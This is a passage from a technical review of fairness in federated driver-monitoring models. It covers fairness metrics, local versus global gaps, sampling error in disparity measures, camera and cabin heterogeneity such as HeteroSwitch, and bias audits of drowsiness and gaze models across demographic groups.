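To write group fairness as a formula, let $\hat y=1$ mean that the system warns the driver, $y=1$ that the driver is really drowsy, and $G$ the driver's group. Demographic parity requires the system to warn both groups equally often:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat y=1\mid G=b)$$

The equalised odds gap compares only people in the same true state, and takes the larger of the two differences:

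$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\bigl|P(\hat y=1\mid G=a,\,y)-P(\hat y=1\mid G=b,\,y)\bigr|$$

For $y=1$, this is the difference in the share of drowsy episodes caught, and for $y=0$, it is the difference in false alarms. Requiring only the share caught to be equal is called equal opportunity.

Demographic parity does not measure whether the warnings are right. If night-shift workers are drowsy in 20% of clips and other drivers in 5%, a perfect system fails demographic parity because it warns night-shift workers four times as often, while a system that issues warnings at random in 10% of clips passes.

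The absolute values in the equalised odds gap stop differences with opposite signs from cancelling. Dilley and colleagues instead add the two differences with their signs. Under their version, a model would get a perfect score if its detection rate for drowsy episodes were 20 percentage points lower for women than for men and its false alarm rate were 20 points higher. They then take the median over clients, so just under half of the clients could have severe gaps without much effect on the result.

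In a federation, one can compute a group gap inside each client (local fairness) or over all clients' data together (global fairness). The two can disagree completely, as in these invented examples with two taxi firms:

| Example | Client | Women: drowsy episodes caught | Men: drowsy episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair inside, unfair overall | Firm with good cameras | 90 of 100 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
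| | Firm with poor cameras | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| | Both together | 54% | 86% |
| Unfair inside, fair overall | Firm 1 | 450 of 500 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| | Firm 2 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| | Both together | 70% | 70% |

In the upper example, each firm's system works equally well for women and men, but most of the women's drowsy episodes happen in the cars with poor cameras. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, illustrate the same effect with two college departments. One accepts 20% of applicants of either sex and the other accepts 80%. Because most women apply to the first and most men to the second, the college accepts 26% of women and 74% of men. They prove that, for a broad class of group measures, a global gap of any size can coexist with local gaps of zero, and vice versa.

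The disagreement is limited if clients have similar mixes of people. Wang, Lee and colleagues prove that for demographic parity and equal opportunity, if no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha+\beta$, where

$$\beta=\max_k\left|\frac{b_k/d_k}{b/d}-1\right|$$

For equal opportunity, $b_k/d_k$ is the ratio of women's to men's drowsy episodes at client $k$, and $b/d$ is the same ratio overall. If every client's ratio is within 5% of the overall ratio and every local gap is zero, the global gap is at most five percentage points. In the upper example, $\beta$ is 8, so the theorem does not limit the global gap.

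Because of this, a server can't work out the global gap by averaging local gaps. It can calculate the global gap exactly if each client sends four counts, which are the number of drowsy episodes and the number caught in each of the two groups. To produce these counts, clients need to have group labels for their drivers, which cars generally lack.

Researchers disagree about which level matters. *FairFed* (2021) treats global fairness as the goal, whereas *LoGoFair* (2025) calls local fairness indispensable because clients use the model locally. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a model that looks fair over all patients but is biased against certain groups at particular hospitals, because the biases cancel out overall. A system that works well for women at Firm 1 doesn't make a woman who drives for Firm 2 any safer, so a carmaker with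 fleet customers needs both the global and local figures. A car with only one driver has no local gap, since there is nobody to compare the driver with.

### Measures that suit a safety warning

When drowsiness is rare, accuracy is a poor basis for any of these measures. If ten hours of driving are cut into 600 one-minute clips and six show a drowsy driver, a model that never warns is right 99% of the time. A model that catches five of the six and gives 12 false alarms is right 97.8% of the time, so it looks worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same point about screening for rare cancers. The model that never warns also satisfies demographic parity and has an equalised odds gap of zero, because it gives no warnings for any client, whether the driver is drowsy or alert.

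It is better to measure misses and false alarms separately for each driver. If a single figure is necessary, it can weight them by their costs:

$$C_k=c_{\text{miss}}\,p_k\,m_k+c_{\text{false}}\,(1-p_k)\,f_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of clips in which driver $k$ is drowsy, $m_k$ is the share of drowsy clips the system misses, and $f_k$ is the share of alert clips in which it gives a false alarm. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted errors over the ten hours total 600 for the silent model and 112 for the useful model. The ratio of 100 is a judgement, and the formula does not account for drivers who may switch the warnings off after many false alarms.

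The formula also shows that drivers with the same miss rate can go unwarned more or less often, depending on how often they become drowsy. With a miss rate of 20%, a night-shift nurse who becomes drowsy at the wheel 30 times a year goes unwarned about six times a year. Someone who becomes drowsy twice a year goes unwarned about once every two and a half years.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum result that the system must reach for every group, rather than equalising results. The system can meet this minimum only by improving results for the groups below it, though results for others may still get worse. For drowsiness warnings, a sensible rule would combine a minimum share of episodes caught for each driver with a maximum number of false alarms per hour. The spread in results between drivers could then help to choose among the models that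 meet both limits.

The EU's drowsiness test already offers such a floor as an option, which requires a sensitivity above 20% for 95% of participants. A system could detect 25% of one person's drowsy episodes and all of another's and still pass, although the European Commission expects systems that meet the floor to perform equally well for all drivers. The approach may spread, since the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a proposal based on the EU regulation in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks these regulations.

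### How chance makes equal clients look unequal

Every per-client result is an estimate from a limited number of clips. If a model's true error rate for a driver is $e$ and the test uses $n$ independent clips, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

If a car has a true error rate of 10% and is tested on 100 clips, the standard error of its measured error rate is 3 percentage points. If a model serves 1,000 such cars equally well, chance alone will produce measured error rates from about 2% to about 20%. The worst tenth of cars will appear to have an average error rate of about 15%, even though every car's true rate is 10%.

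Real tests are usually less precise than this. Only drowsy clips count towards a miss rate, and with ten of them, a 10% miss rate has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Clips from the same drive also resemble each other, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 independent clips. The EU test requires only one drowsy episode from each participant, and the sensitivity for a participant with one episode can only be 0 or 100%.

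Chance affects the five-driver comparison too. If each driver had 100 test clips, model A's 25-point difference between driver 5 and any other driver would be about five times its standard error, so it would almost certainly be real. Model B's five-point difference would be smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this error has a direction. They examined six common measures of disparity, including variance and the difference between the best and worst groups, and all six came out too high on average. For variance, the excess is known exactly:

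$$\text{expected observed variance}=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

The correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and reports zero if the result is negative. In the fleet of 1,000 equal cars, the observed variance would be about 9 and the average squared standard error is also 9, so the corrected variance is about zero. Jain's index has the same problem because it depends only on the ratio of variance to the squared average. Without a correction, the index makes a federation look less fair than it is.

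Researchers often express uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data many times and recalculates the measure each time. This resampling adds random variation of its own, so Lum and colleagues roughly double the correction they subtract. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no true differences between groups. The 95% intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero with no correction or a single correction, but 99.7% did with the double correction. They also tested how often a model that predicts income from census data correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities, while the corrected ones included zero. This doesn't prove that the model treated the groups equally, since some groups were too small to tell.

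To measure the worst decile, a carmaker can split each car's test clips in two, then use one half to find the worst tenth of cars and the other half to measure them. If the model works equally well on all the cars, the second measurement will be close to 10% again.

### Why the test needs held-out drivers

Testing on more clips from the same drivers reduces sampling error but doesn't measure the participation gap, which is the drop in performance on clients that took no part in training. Variance and worst-decile results should also be computed on held-out drivers, since a model that performs evenly across the drivers it was trained on can still vary widely across new ones.

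Yuan and colleagues point out that the participation gap also measures what a client gains by contributing data, which they see as a possible incentive to join. In a safety system, the gap is also a fairness problem, because drivers who refuse to take part in training would get worse protection.

The number of held-out drivers limits what a test can find. If a system fails for one driver in twenty, a test with ten randomly chosen drivers has a 60% chance of including no such driver. It takes 59 drivers to bring that chance below 5%. The EU rule makes the test cleaner by requiring participants who had no part in developing the system, but the minimum is only ten.

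### Fairness for whom?

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, criticize researchers for picking fairness metrics without asking who is harmed and how. They reviewed 121 papers and found that many never specify whether the goal is to protect institutions or individual users. Most papers used standard machine-learning datasets divided among simulated clients, and fewer than 10% included tests on data from a specific application area.

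The objection holds for the client measures above, because they don't depend on which driver gets which accuracy. If drivers 1 and 5 swapped results, every model's average, variance and worst-driver accuracy would stay the same. These measures also don't distinguish between a driver 5 who has a smudged camera and one who belongs to a group that the model serves badly everywhere. This is partly desirable, because a fairness measure should not depend on which individual got which result. But a developer has to check the individual results to find out whom the model serves worst. Group measures do take account of who the drivers are, but only through groups that someone has chosen and recorded, and the size of a gap doesn't show which group is worse off.

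The objection is strongest against measures that tie a client's results to its contribution. Dilley and colleagues call a federation fair to individuals if each client's accuracy is proportional to its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding its updates to those of different combinations of other clients. Model A would get a perfect score if the contributions of drivers 1 to 4 and of driver 5 were in the ratio 95 to 70. Taik and colleagues argue that such schemes can penalise clients whose data merely differ from the majority's, and that they protect the system from free-riders more than they protect its users. A driver with an unusual face may contribute little to everyone else's accuracy but needs the warning just as much. Contribution-based ideas of fairness remain common. Three of the seven notions of fairness listed in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar,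 Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) concern the rewards that clients receive and how long they wait for them.

The experiments used to test the metrics are also consistent with the criticism. Dilley and colleagues used handwritten digits, object classes in images and anomalous internet traffic as the "sensitive attributes". Tests on such data can show that a formula works, but not whether it detects harm to people.

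Other measures are better. The gain over a standalone model shows whether taking part has left a client worse off, and a minimum share of drowsy episodes that the system must detect relates directly to the harm, which is undetected drowsiness. But all of these measures count only the driver, and passengers and people in other cars may also be hurt when a system misses a drowsy driver.

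## How differences between cameras bias a shared model

In the toy fleet, cameras A and B differed only in the value of $w$ that suited them best. Real cameras can differ at every stage between the lens and the finished image, so two cameras can produce different-looking images of the same yawn.

### From lens to image file

In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) describe how a phone turns light into a picture. The sensor first records RAW data, meaning readings that no software has processed. Software then turns the readings into a picture in several stages, and manufacturers use different methods at each stage.

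| Stage | What happens | How cameras can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | The lens focuses light on a grid of points, which measure its brightness. | Focal length, aperture, pixel size and resolution |
| Demosaicing | Each point of a colour sensor measures only red, green or blue. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. | Some methods follow edges in the picture, while others merge neighbouring points and lose detail. |
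| Noise removal | Software smooths out random speckle. | Stronger smoothing also removes fine detail. |
| Colour correction | White balance rescales the three colours so that white objects look white in any light. Gamut mapping then converts the colours to a standard range. | One method assumes that the picture's average colour is grey, another that its brightest point is white. |
| Tone correction | A curve adjusts brightness and contrast. | The shape of the curve |
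| Compression | Software discards detail to make the file smaller. | How much detail it discards |

In a car with red seats, for instance, a camera that adjusts colours so the image averages to grey would weaken the red everywhere and give the driver's face a greenish or bluish tint. A camera that adjusts colours based on the brightest point in the image would probably leave the face closer to its natural colour.

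The sensors already differ before any software runs. *RAWild* (2026) uses images from four sensors whose readings range from 10 bits, or about a thousand brightness levels, to 24 bits, or nearly 17 million. In *MERIT* (2026), RAW images of similar scenes from five cameras differ substantially in tone, exposure and noise. The finished pictures look more alike to people, but a neural network may still pick up differences that people overlook.

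### Nine phones and one screen

The effect of the camera alone is hard to measure because people with different cameras usually photograph different things. In the images that *RAWild* uses, some kinds of object are associated with particular devices, and one of the four sensors appears only in the test set. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by photographing the same pictures with nine phones: a high-end, a mid-range and a low-end model from each of Samsung, LG and Google. To keep lighting, position and subject the same, they fixed each phone on a tripod in a dark room and pointed it at a monitor showing pictures of 12 kinds of thing, such as ambulances, French loaves and orangutans.

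They then trained federated models on images from one type of phone at a time and tested each model on all nine. Each model did best on the phone it was trained on, and its accuracy fell by 19.4% on average on the others. The smallest loss was 1.0%, when a model trained on Google's Pixel 2 was tested on the Pixel 5. The largest was 50.7%, when a model trained on Samsung's Galaxy S9 was tested on the newer S22. The S9 model lost only 10.6% on LG's Velvet, so a shared brand does not guarantee similar images. Swapping the training and test phones also changed the loss. A model trained on LG's G7 lost 32.7% on the Pixel 5, while a model trained on the Pixel 5 lost 20.0% on the G7.

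To find out where the differences arise, Kim and colleagues repeated the test with RAW data. The average loss for each target phone was between 31.7% and 56.4%, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for finished pictures. The software in the phones therefore removes part of the difference between the sensors, but it can also create differences. Kim and colleagues trained a model on images from one fixed processing chain and then changed a single stage for the test images. Changes to colour and tone mattered most. Accuracy fell by 56.0% when they left out white balance and by 49.2% when they left out tone correction. These figures probably overstate the differences between real phones, which all correct colour and tone in some way.

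### When some phones outnumber others

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed the phones in one federation, roughly in proportion to their market shares. The Galaxy S6 and S9 together made up 65% of the clients. Accuracy on the other seven phones was between 3.2% and 16.9% lower than on these two, which fits the earlier finding that averaging favours the majority. However, accuracy was lowest on the S22, the third most common phone. The last column of the table, taken from the first experiment, may explain this. It shows, for each phone, how much accuracy models from the other eight phones lost on average when they ran on it.

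| Phone | Share of clients | Average loss of other phones' models |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S6 | 38% | 20.3% |
| Galaxy S9 | 27% | 13.8% |
| Galaxy S22 | 12% | 33.6% |
| LG G4 | 8% | 21.7% |
| LG G7 | 5% | 13.3% |
| Nexus 5X | 4% | 16.7% |
| Pixel 2 | 3% | 18.3% |
| LG Velvet | 2% | 15.6% |
| Pixel 5 | 1% | 21.2% |

The S22's images differed most from those of the other phones, and Kim and colleagues suspect this is because of its more advanced processing. Its 12% share was not enough to make up for the difference. The LG Velvet had a much smaller share, but models trained on other phones already worked fairly well on it. A shared model for cars could likewise work worst with the newest and most expensive camera. To predict which cars the model will serve badly, a carmaker would need to know both how unusual each camera's images are and how many cars have that camera.

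Kim and colleagues also left each phone out of training in turn and compared the result with a federation in which all nine took part equally. Accuracy for the S9 fell when it was left out, as one would expect. Accuracy for the S6, Nexus 5X and G4, which are older phones with lower resolution and simpler processing, generally rose when they were left out. The reason is unclear, but the result means that adding a camera's images to the training data does not always help the cars that have that camera.

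### How HeteroSwitch works

HeteroSwitch tries to stop the model from relying on the look of the most familiar cameras. The server keeps a running average of the training loss from earlier rounds:

$$L_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow \alpha L_{\text{latest}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{avg}}$$

Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so the latest round makes up nine tenths of the average. In each round, a client then does the following:

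1. It computes the global model's loss on its own images before training.
2. If this loss is below the running average, the model already fits the client's images well, perhaps because many other clients have similar cameras. The client then randomly alters the colour and tone of its images. It multiplies red, green and blue by three random numbers close to 1, and raises the brightness values to a random power.
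3. If the loss is above the average, the client leaves its images as they are, so that the model can learn what is particular to its camera.
4. The client trains its copy of the model. If it altered its images, it also keeps an average of all the versions that the copy passes through, one for each batch of images. Such an average tends to be less sensitive to small changes in the images.
5. If the client altered its images and its training loss was also below the running average, it sends the averaged version to the server. Otherwise it sends the last version.

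A low loss is an imperfect sign of a familiar camera. In driver monitoring, a car whose driver hardly ever yawns would have a low loss because "no yawn" is nearly always the right answer. HeteroSwitch would then alter that car's images even if its camera were rare.

The method's settings show that it relies far more on tone than on colour. Kim and colleagues tried several strengths for each alteration and chose the weakest for colour and the strongest for tone. At the chosen strength, white balance changes each colour by at most 0.1%, or about a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The power for tone varies between 0.1 and 1.9, so a mid-grey of 0.5 can become anything from 0.27 (dark) to 0.93 (nearly white).

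### Large gains in the laboratory, small ones outside it

Kim and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated clients, 20 of which took part in each of 1,000 rounds. The variance in the table is the variance of accuracy across phone types. They use worst-case accuracy to measure how well a model performs on phones it has not seen.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Variance |
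|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.01% | 61.17% | 8.63 |
| FedProx | 65.16% | 61.50% | 8.43 |
| SCAFFOLD | 66.18% | 57.50% | 7.53 |
| q-FedAvg | 64.95% | 59.38% | 5.40 |
| Random colour and tone for all clients | 66.81% | 63.83% | 2.58 |
| The same, plus averaged versions for all clients | 66.29% | 64.50% | 2.74 |
| HeteroSwitch | 67.38% | 64.71% | 1.77 |

HeteroSwitch has the best figure in every column. It raises both average and worst-case accuracy, so it doesn't level down. But most of the gain comes from the random alterations. Applying them to every client achieves nearly nine tenths of the fall in variance and three quarters of the rise in worst-case accuracy. A developer who wanted a simple method could use the alterations without the switch.

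The comparison with q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients the model serves badly, is less informative. Kim and colleagues set its strength to one millionth, so a client with four times another's loss gets only about a millionth more weight. That is almost no reweighting, yet the variance still fell from 8.63 to 5.40. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from chance or implementation details. The test is also little evidence of what stronger reweighting could do for unusual cameras.

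The results also depended on the neural network. With ShuffleNet, HeteroSwitch reduced the variance from 10.92 to 4.24, but average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points while the worst case rose by only half a point, so most of the improvement in equality came from lowering the higher accuracies. With SqueezeNet, FedAvg learned nothing, so its variance was zero and its average accuracy was 8.33%, the same as random guessing among 12 classes. HeteroSwitch raised the average to 31.86% and the variance to 1.70.

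HeteroSwitch helped less on FLAIR, a collection of photographs that real users took with more than a thousand types of device. It lowered the variance between devices by 6.3%, from 265.79 to 249.02, compared with 79.5% in the laboratory. The standard deviation fell from 16.3 to 15.8 percentage points. Average precision, the measure of performance in this test, hardly changed (47.72% with FedAvg and 47.80% with HeteroSwitch). FedProx increased the variance to 313.67.

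One likely reason for the difference is that FLAIR's users also photographed different things, which altering colour and tone cannot correct. Another is sampling error, because some of the thousand device types probably have few test images. The laboratory figures are good evidence that differences between cameras alone can make a shared model more accurate on some devices than on others. The FLAIR result is the better guide to how much HeteroSwitch would help a mixed fleet on the road.

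### Noisy cameras and missed classes

Poor sensors can also make a model worse at recognising particular things, even for clients with good sensors. In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024) split the ten classes of images in CIFAR-10 evenly among five simulated clients and added random noise to the images of two. Without noise, a model trained with FedAvg recognised 92% of the images in its best class and 72% in its worst for every client. Strong noise lowered the figure for the worst class to 48% for the two noisy clients and 61% for the three clean ones. The best class stayed above 90% for every client, so an average across classes would have hidden much of the damage.

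Their remedy gives more weight to the classes that the model recognises badly. At the start, each client estimates how likely its images are to belong to each class, and the server combines these estimates. During training, clients multiply the weight of a class by a factor that grows with its loss. A penalty keeps the numbers in the model small, because heavy weights can lead a network to memorise its training images, and a threshold stops the best class from getting much worse. With strong noise, the method raised recognition of the worst class from 48% to 58% for noisy clients and from 61% to 66% for clean ones. TERM, an earlier method that gives more weight to large losses, did better for the clean clients, at 69%, but worse for the noisy ones, at 53%.

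SCAFFOLD, the correction for client drift, recognised only 5% of the worst class for the noisy clients in this experiment. It also had the lowest worst-case accuracy in Kim and colleagues' test. Selialia and colleagues suggest that it may not correct for how noise shifts the images' statistics. Neither experiment involved drivers, but both are a reason to check results for each type of camera before using SCAFFOLD in a mixed fleet.

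The "groups" in this study are image classes, not groups of people, so it does not show that noisy cameras discriminate by sex or skin tone. In driver monitoring, though, if "drowsy" is the hardest class to recognise, noisy cameras in some cars could lead to more missed episodes of drowsiness in all of them. The evidence for this is limited, because the study used only four or five clients, all of which took part in every round, and added random noise is a crude imitation of a cheap sensor. The method also requires a group label for each image, and Selialia and colleagues acknowledge that differences can persist when the noise is severe.

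Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 of HeteroSwitch or this method are hard to find. Medical researchers, whose scanners differ in much the same way as phones, have continued to test related ideas. In *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), HarmoFL, a method that reduces style differences between clients' images, scored 0.946 on skin images from different devices. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

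### Infrared cameras

Many driver-monitoring cameras don't record colour. They light the face with infrared, which people cannot see, so that they also work at night. *Synthetic Distracted Driving (SynDD2) dataset for analyzing distracted behaviors* (2022) presents a research dataset that is also infrared, filmed by three cameras in a car. Drive&Act, the dataset *TransDARC* (2022) uses to test a system for recognising drivers' activities, contains five near-infrared views, plus colour, depth and infrared recordings from another sensor.

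A purely infrared camera usually records only brightness, so it needs no demosaicing, white balance or gamut mapping. The largest effect in Kim and colleagues' test of the processing stages, the 56.0% loss without white balance, therefore cannot occur in such a camera. Infrared cameras can still differ in tone correction, noise removal, compression, lenses and sensors. HeteroSwitch may work better on infrared images than expected for a method designed for colour photographs, since its chosen settings hardly change colour. Kim and colleagues did not try it on infrared images, but they adapted it to heart recordings from four types of sensor by replacing the colour and tone changes with a random filter. The average deviation between heart rates predicted for the same person fell from 31.8% to 18.3%.

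Infrared images also vary with the strength and position of the lamp, and a lamp close to the lens can cause reflections in glasses. Sunlight contains infrared too, so a camera that works well at night may work poorly when low sun lights one side of the face.

### Angle and cabin

Kim and colleagues kept the angle and surroundings the same for all nine phones, but both vary across cars. *When To Adapt?* (2026), on federated medical imaging, separates differences between clients into style, which includes hardware, contrast and noise, and content, which includes viewpoint and camera position. The distinction is useful for cars because changing an image's brightness can imitate another sensor but cannot show the side of a face that the camera never saw.

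The best evidence on camera angle comes from images of drivers, although not from federated learning. *100-Driver*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, introduced a dataset of more than 470,000 images of 100 drivers, taken by four cameras in five vehicles. Cameras 1 to 3 show the driver from the front, less than 30° apart, and camera 4 shows the driver from the side. In *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on daytime images from one camera at a time and tested it on images from the others. The table shows the network's accuracy.

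| Training camera | Test on camera 1 | Test on camera 2 | Test on camera 3 | Test on camera 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 76.5% | 56.6% | 27.8% | 4.8% |
| Camera 2 | 47.0% | 73.4% | 47.0% | 8.2% |
| Camera 3 | 26.1% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| Camera 4 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 17.3% | 80.5% |

Changing the camera angle by less than 30° cut accuracy from about 77% to 28%. When the network was transferred between the side view and camera 1, it did about as well as random guessing among the dataset's 22 activities. The worst losses are larger than any that Kim and colleagues found between phones, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Lighting mattered less. A network trained on daytime images from camera 1 was still right on 57.2% of the same camera's nighttime images.

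The cabin also affected accuracy. With camera 1, a network trained on images from a Mazda was right 72.6% of the time in the Mazda, 61.4% in a Hyundai, 58.8% in a Lynk & Co and 45.8% in an Ankai. Some of this drop may be due to different drivers. But when Duan and colleagues mapped which parts of an image a network relied on, it was often the background, such as windows, mirrors and the control panel, rather than the driver. Cropping the image to the face, as in FedADAS, removes most of the cabin, but it leaves the camera angle unchanged and doesn't help detect a phone in the driver's hand.

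These figures come from a training method that Duan and colleagues designed to reduce the network's reliance on the background. The network learns a range of scores for each activity, rather than learning that one activity is certainly right, and the target scores vary at random during training. This helped a great deal between vehicles, where ordinary training had reached only 27.7% accuracy in the Hyundai. It hardly helped between front and side views, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the driver's posture looking entirely different from the side.

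Celona et al. (2026) address camera angle with a network designed to separate what the driver is doing from where the camera is, and to discard the information about the camera. They test it by leaving one camera out of training, by day and by night, which shows what would happen if a carmaker moved the camera in next year's model. They report better results than earlier methods, including on other collections of driver images.

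These results don't show how a federation with several camera positions would behave, because the networks learned from one camera at a time or from pooled images. A federated model could learn from every position in the fleet, and there is some evidence that this variety helps. Duan and colleagues trained a network on driver images and tested it on a separate collection. With ordinary training, it was right 61% or 57% of the time when it learned from either of two collections alone, and 75% when it learned from both. The risk is that cars with a rare camera position end up like the Galaxy S22, with images too unusual for the model to learn well from their small share of the fleet.

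Carmakers have one advantage over the makers of phone apps, whose software must run on thousands of devices they did not design. A carmaker knows which camera each car has, where it is mounted and what software processes its images. It can use the same processing in all its cars, which would remove differences caused by software. It can also report misses and false alarms separately for each combination of camera and cabin, without knowing anything about the driver.

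## Which drivers monitoring models serve worse

A monitoring model can work well for one driver and badly for another, even with the same camera in the same cabin. The studies that compare groups of people all used models trained on data pooled in one place, so they show which groups a model may serve badly before federated learning adds any effects.

### Darker-skinned drivers

About 81% of South Africans identify as black, but many of the country's cars are imports, and public datasets for training drowsiness detectors contain few dark-skinned people. Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2020), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, tested how well such detectors work on South African faces. They took existing image-recognition networks and retrained the last layers on each of three public datasets:

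- NTHU-drowsy has videos of 18 people pretending to drive, plus four more people for evaluation.
- DROZY has videos of 14 people, 11 of them women.
- CEW has online photographs of 2,423 people, about half of them with closed eyes. It is the only one of the three with any dark-skinned people, and it has only a few.

The networks were between 85.3% and 98.7% accurate on images held out from the datasets they were trained on. Ngxande and colleagues then tested them on 30,348 images from online videos of South Africans with a wide range of skin tones. The networks trained on NTHU-drowsy and DROZY were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between "awake" and "drowsy". Those trained on CEW lost little accuracy.

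The fall to 50% is weak evidence about skin tone, because the South African videos probably also differed from the training data in camera, lighting and setting, and a model that guesses for everyone is equally inaccurate for every group. The CEW result is more informative. Ngxande and colleagues arranged the test images in a grid, with similar-looking faces close together, and coloured each image by the size of the network's error. The errors clustered among the darker faces, although average accuracy was high.

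This method doesn't need skin tone or ethnicity labels, which cars rarely have. But it compares images pixel by pixel, so a badly lit picture of a light-skinned person could be grouped with the darker faces. The study also gives no error rates by skin tone and doesn't separate missed drowsiness from false alarms.

In *Bias Remediation in Driver Drowsiness Detection Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), the same researchers later used the grid to find faces on which a model failed. They then produced more training images for those cases with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They report that retraining improved detection for under-represented ethnic groups. The approach still depends on real examples, since an image generator can't learn features missing from its training data.

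### Sex, ethnicity and the direction of errors

In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) audited a model that judges drowsiness from the duration, size, speed and frequency of blinks. They used 180 colour videos of about ten minutes each, in which 60 people filmed themselves when they felt alert, "low vigilant" or drowsy. The model assigns each video to one of these three states, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

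The dataset's creators had trained the model repeatedly and kept the version that did best on the test videos. Grzelak and Brandao got 67.2% accuracy with that procedure and 59.4% when they chose the version without using the test videos. The table shows results by group for this stricter procedure, and for models trained without anyone from that group.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Accuracy with the group left out of training |
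|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9 | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| Men | 51 | 57.5% | 56.2% |
| Caucasian | 10 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Non-white Hispanic | 5 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| East Asian | 7 | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Indo-Aryan and Dravidian | 30 | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 8 | 50.0% | 62.5% |

These groups are small. Each person supplied three videos, so the model was right on 12 of 24 videos of Middle Eastern participants and 20 of 30 videos of Caucasian participants. That difference is little more than one standard error, and so is the difference between women and men. Grzelak and Brandao also conclude that the model works poorly on groups missing from its training data, but the table only partly supports this. Leaving a group out lowered the model's accuracy on that group in three cases, raised it in three and made no difference in one.

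The groups differed more clearly in the direction of the errors. When Middle Eastern participants felt low vigilant, the model labelled them drowsy in 88% of videos (seven of eight). The figure was 66% for Indo-Aryan and Dravidian participants, 43% for East Asian participants, and 20% for both Caucasian and non-white Hispanic participants. Whether this bias causes false alarms depends on when the car gives a warning. Grzelak and Brandao published full error tables from the stricter test for two groups, and we can use these to compare two warning rules.

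| Warning rule | Error | Middle Eastern | Indo-Aryan and Dravidian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only at "drowsy" | Drowsy videos missed | 25% | 37% |
| | False alarms in alert videos | 0% | 0% |
| Warn at "low vigilant" or "drowsy" | Drowsy videos missed | 0% | 10% |
| | False alarms in alert videos | 37% | 10% |

Under the first rule, nobody who felt alert would get a warning, but some drowsy people in both groups would go without one. The second rule detects more drowsiness but gives false alarms in over a third of the alert videos of Middle Eastern participants. Grzelak and Brandao warn that insurers using the model could charge some ethnic groups more even if those groups were no drowsier than others.

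The higher accuracy for women doesn't hold for every model either. In ALFIE's audit, a different model missed drowsy women about twice as often as drowsy men. Accuracy may be higher for women here because the software recorded about twice as many blink sequences per woman as per man. Men often touched their faces and beards, which caused the software to miss or misread blinks. But the number of sequences doesn't explain the ethnic differences, since non-white Hispanic participants had the fewest. Participants also rated their own drowsiness, so groups that rate themselves differently would appear to have different error rates.

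### Where the driver is looking

Distraction warnings depend on estimating where the driver is looking. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested five recent gaze models on two general image collections, neither made up of drivers. All five models were trained on one of these, Gaze360, which has 197,588 images. About 60% of the images show people labelled Caucasian, 32% Asian and under 7% Afro-American. The numbers of men and women are similar. A face-analysis model assigned these labels and a person checked them.

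On Gaze360, all five models were most accurate for Caucasian people, with average errors of 9.8 to 10.7 degrees. Average errors were 10.2 to 11.4 degrees for Asian people and 10.7 to 12.3 degrees for Afro-American people. Men had slightly larger errors than women. Each model's average errors for Afro-American and Caucasian people differed by at most 1.5 degrees. On a dashboard 80 cm away, 1.5 degrees is about 2 cm, whereas an error of 10 degrees is about 14 cm.

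The difference was sometimes larger on the second collection, GazeCapture, which the models were not trained on. One model, CrossGaze, had an average error of 16.8 degrees for Caucasian people and 21.2 for Afro-American people. Four of the five models were least accurate for Afro-American people. The exception, MCGaze, had errors of around 40 degrees for everyone, which is too large to be useful in a car.

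Akgül and colleagues find most of the differences statistically significant, but their test assumes that every image is independent. Many images show the same person in the same recording, so the results are less certain than the test indicates. The size of an error in degrees also doesn't show how it affects warnings. A model that places a driver's gaze too high can miss a look at the lap, while one that places it too low can give a false alarm when the driver is watching the road.

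They then tried three ways of reducing the differences: duplicating images of smaller groups, selecting those images more often during training, and giving them more weight in the loss. Five models, two collections, four pairs of groups and four fairness measures gave 160 comparisons per method. No method helped reliably. Duplication improved 68 comparisons and the other two methods improved 77 each, while the rest either stayed the same or got worse.

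The results ranged from a real gain to severe levelling down:

- With duplication, the PureGaze model became more accurate for all three ethnic groups on Gaze360. Its error for Afro-American people fell from 12.3 to 11.8 degrees.
- With duplication, CrossGaze's error for Afro-American people on the same collection rose from 10.7 to 11.5 degrees.
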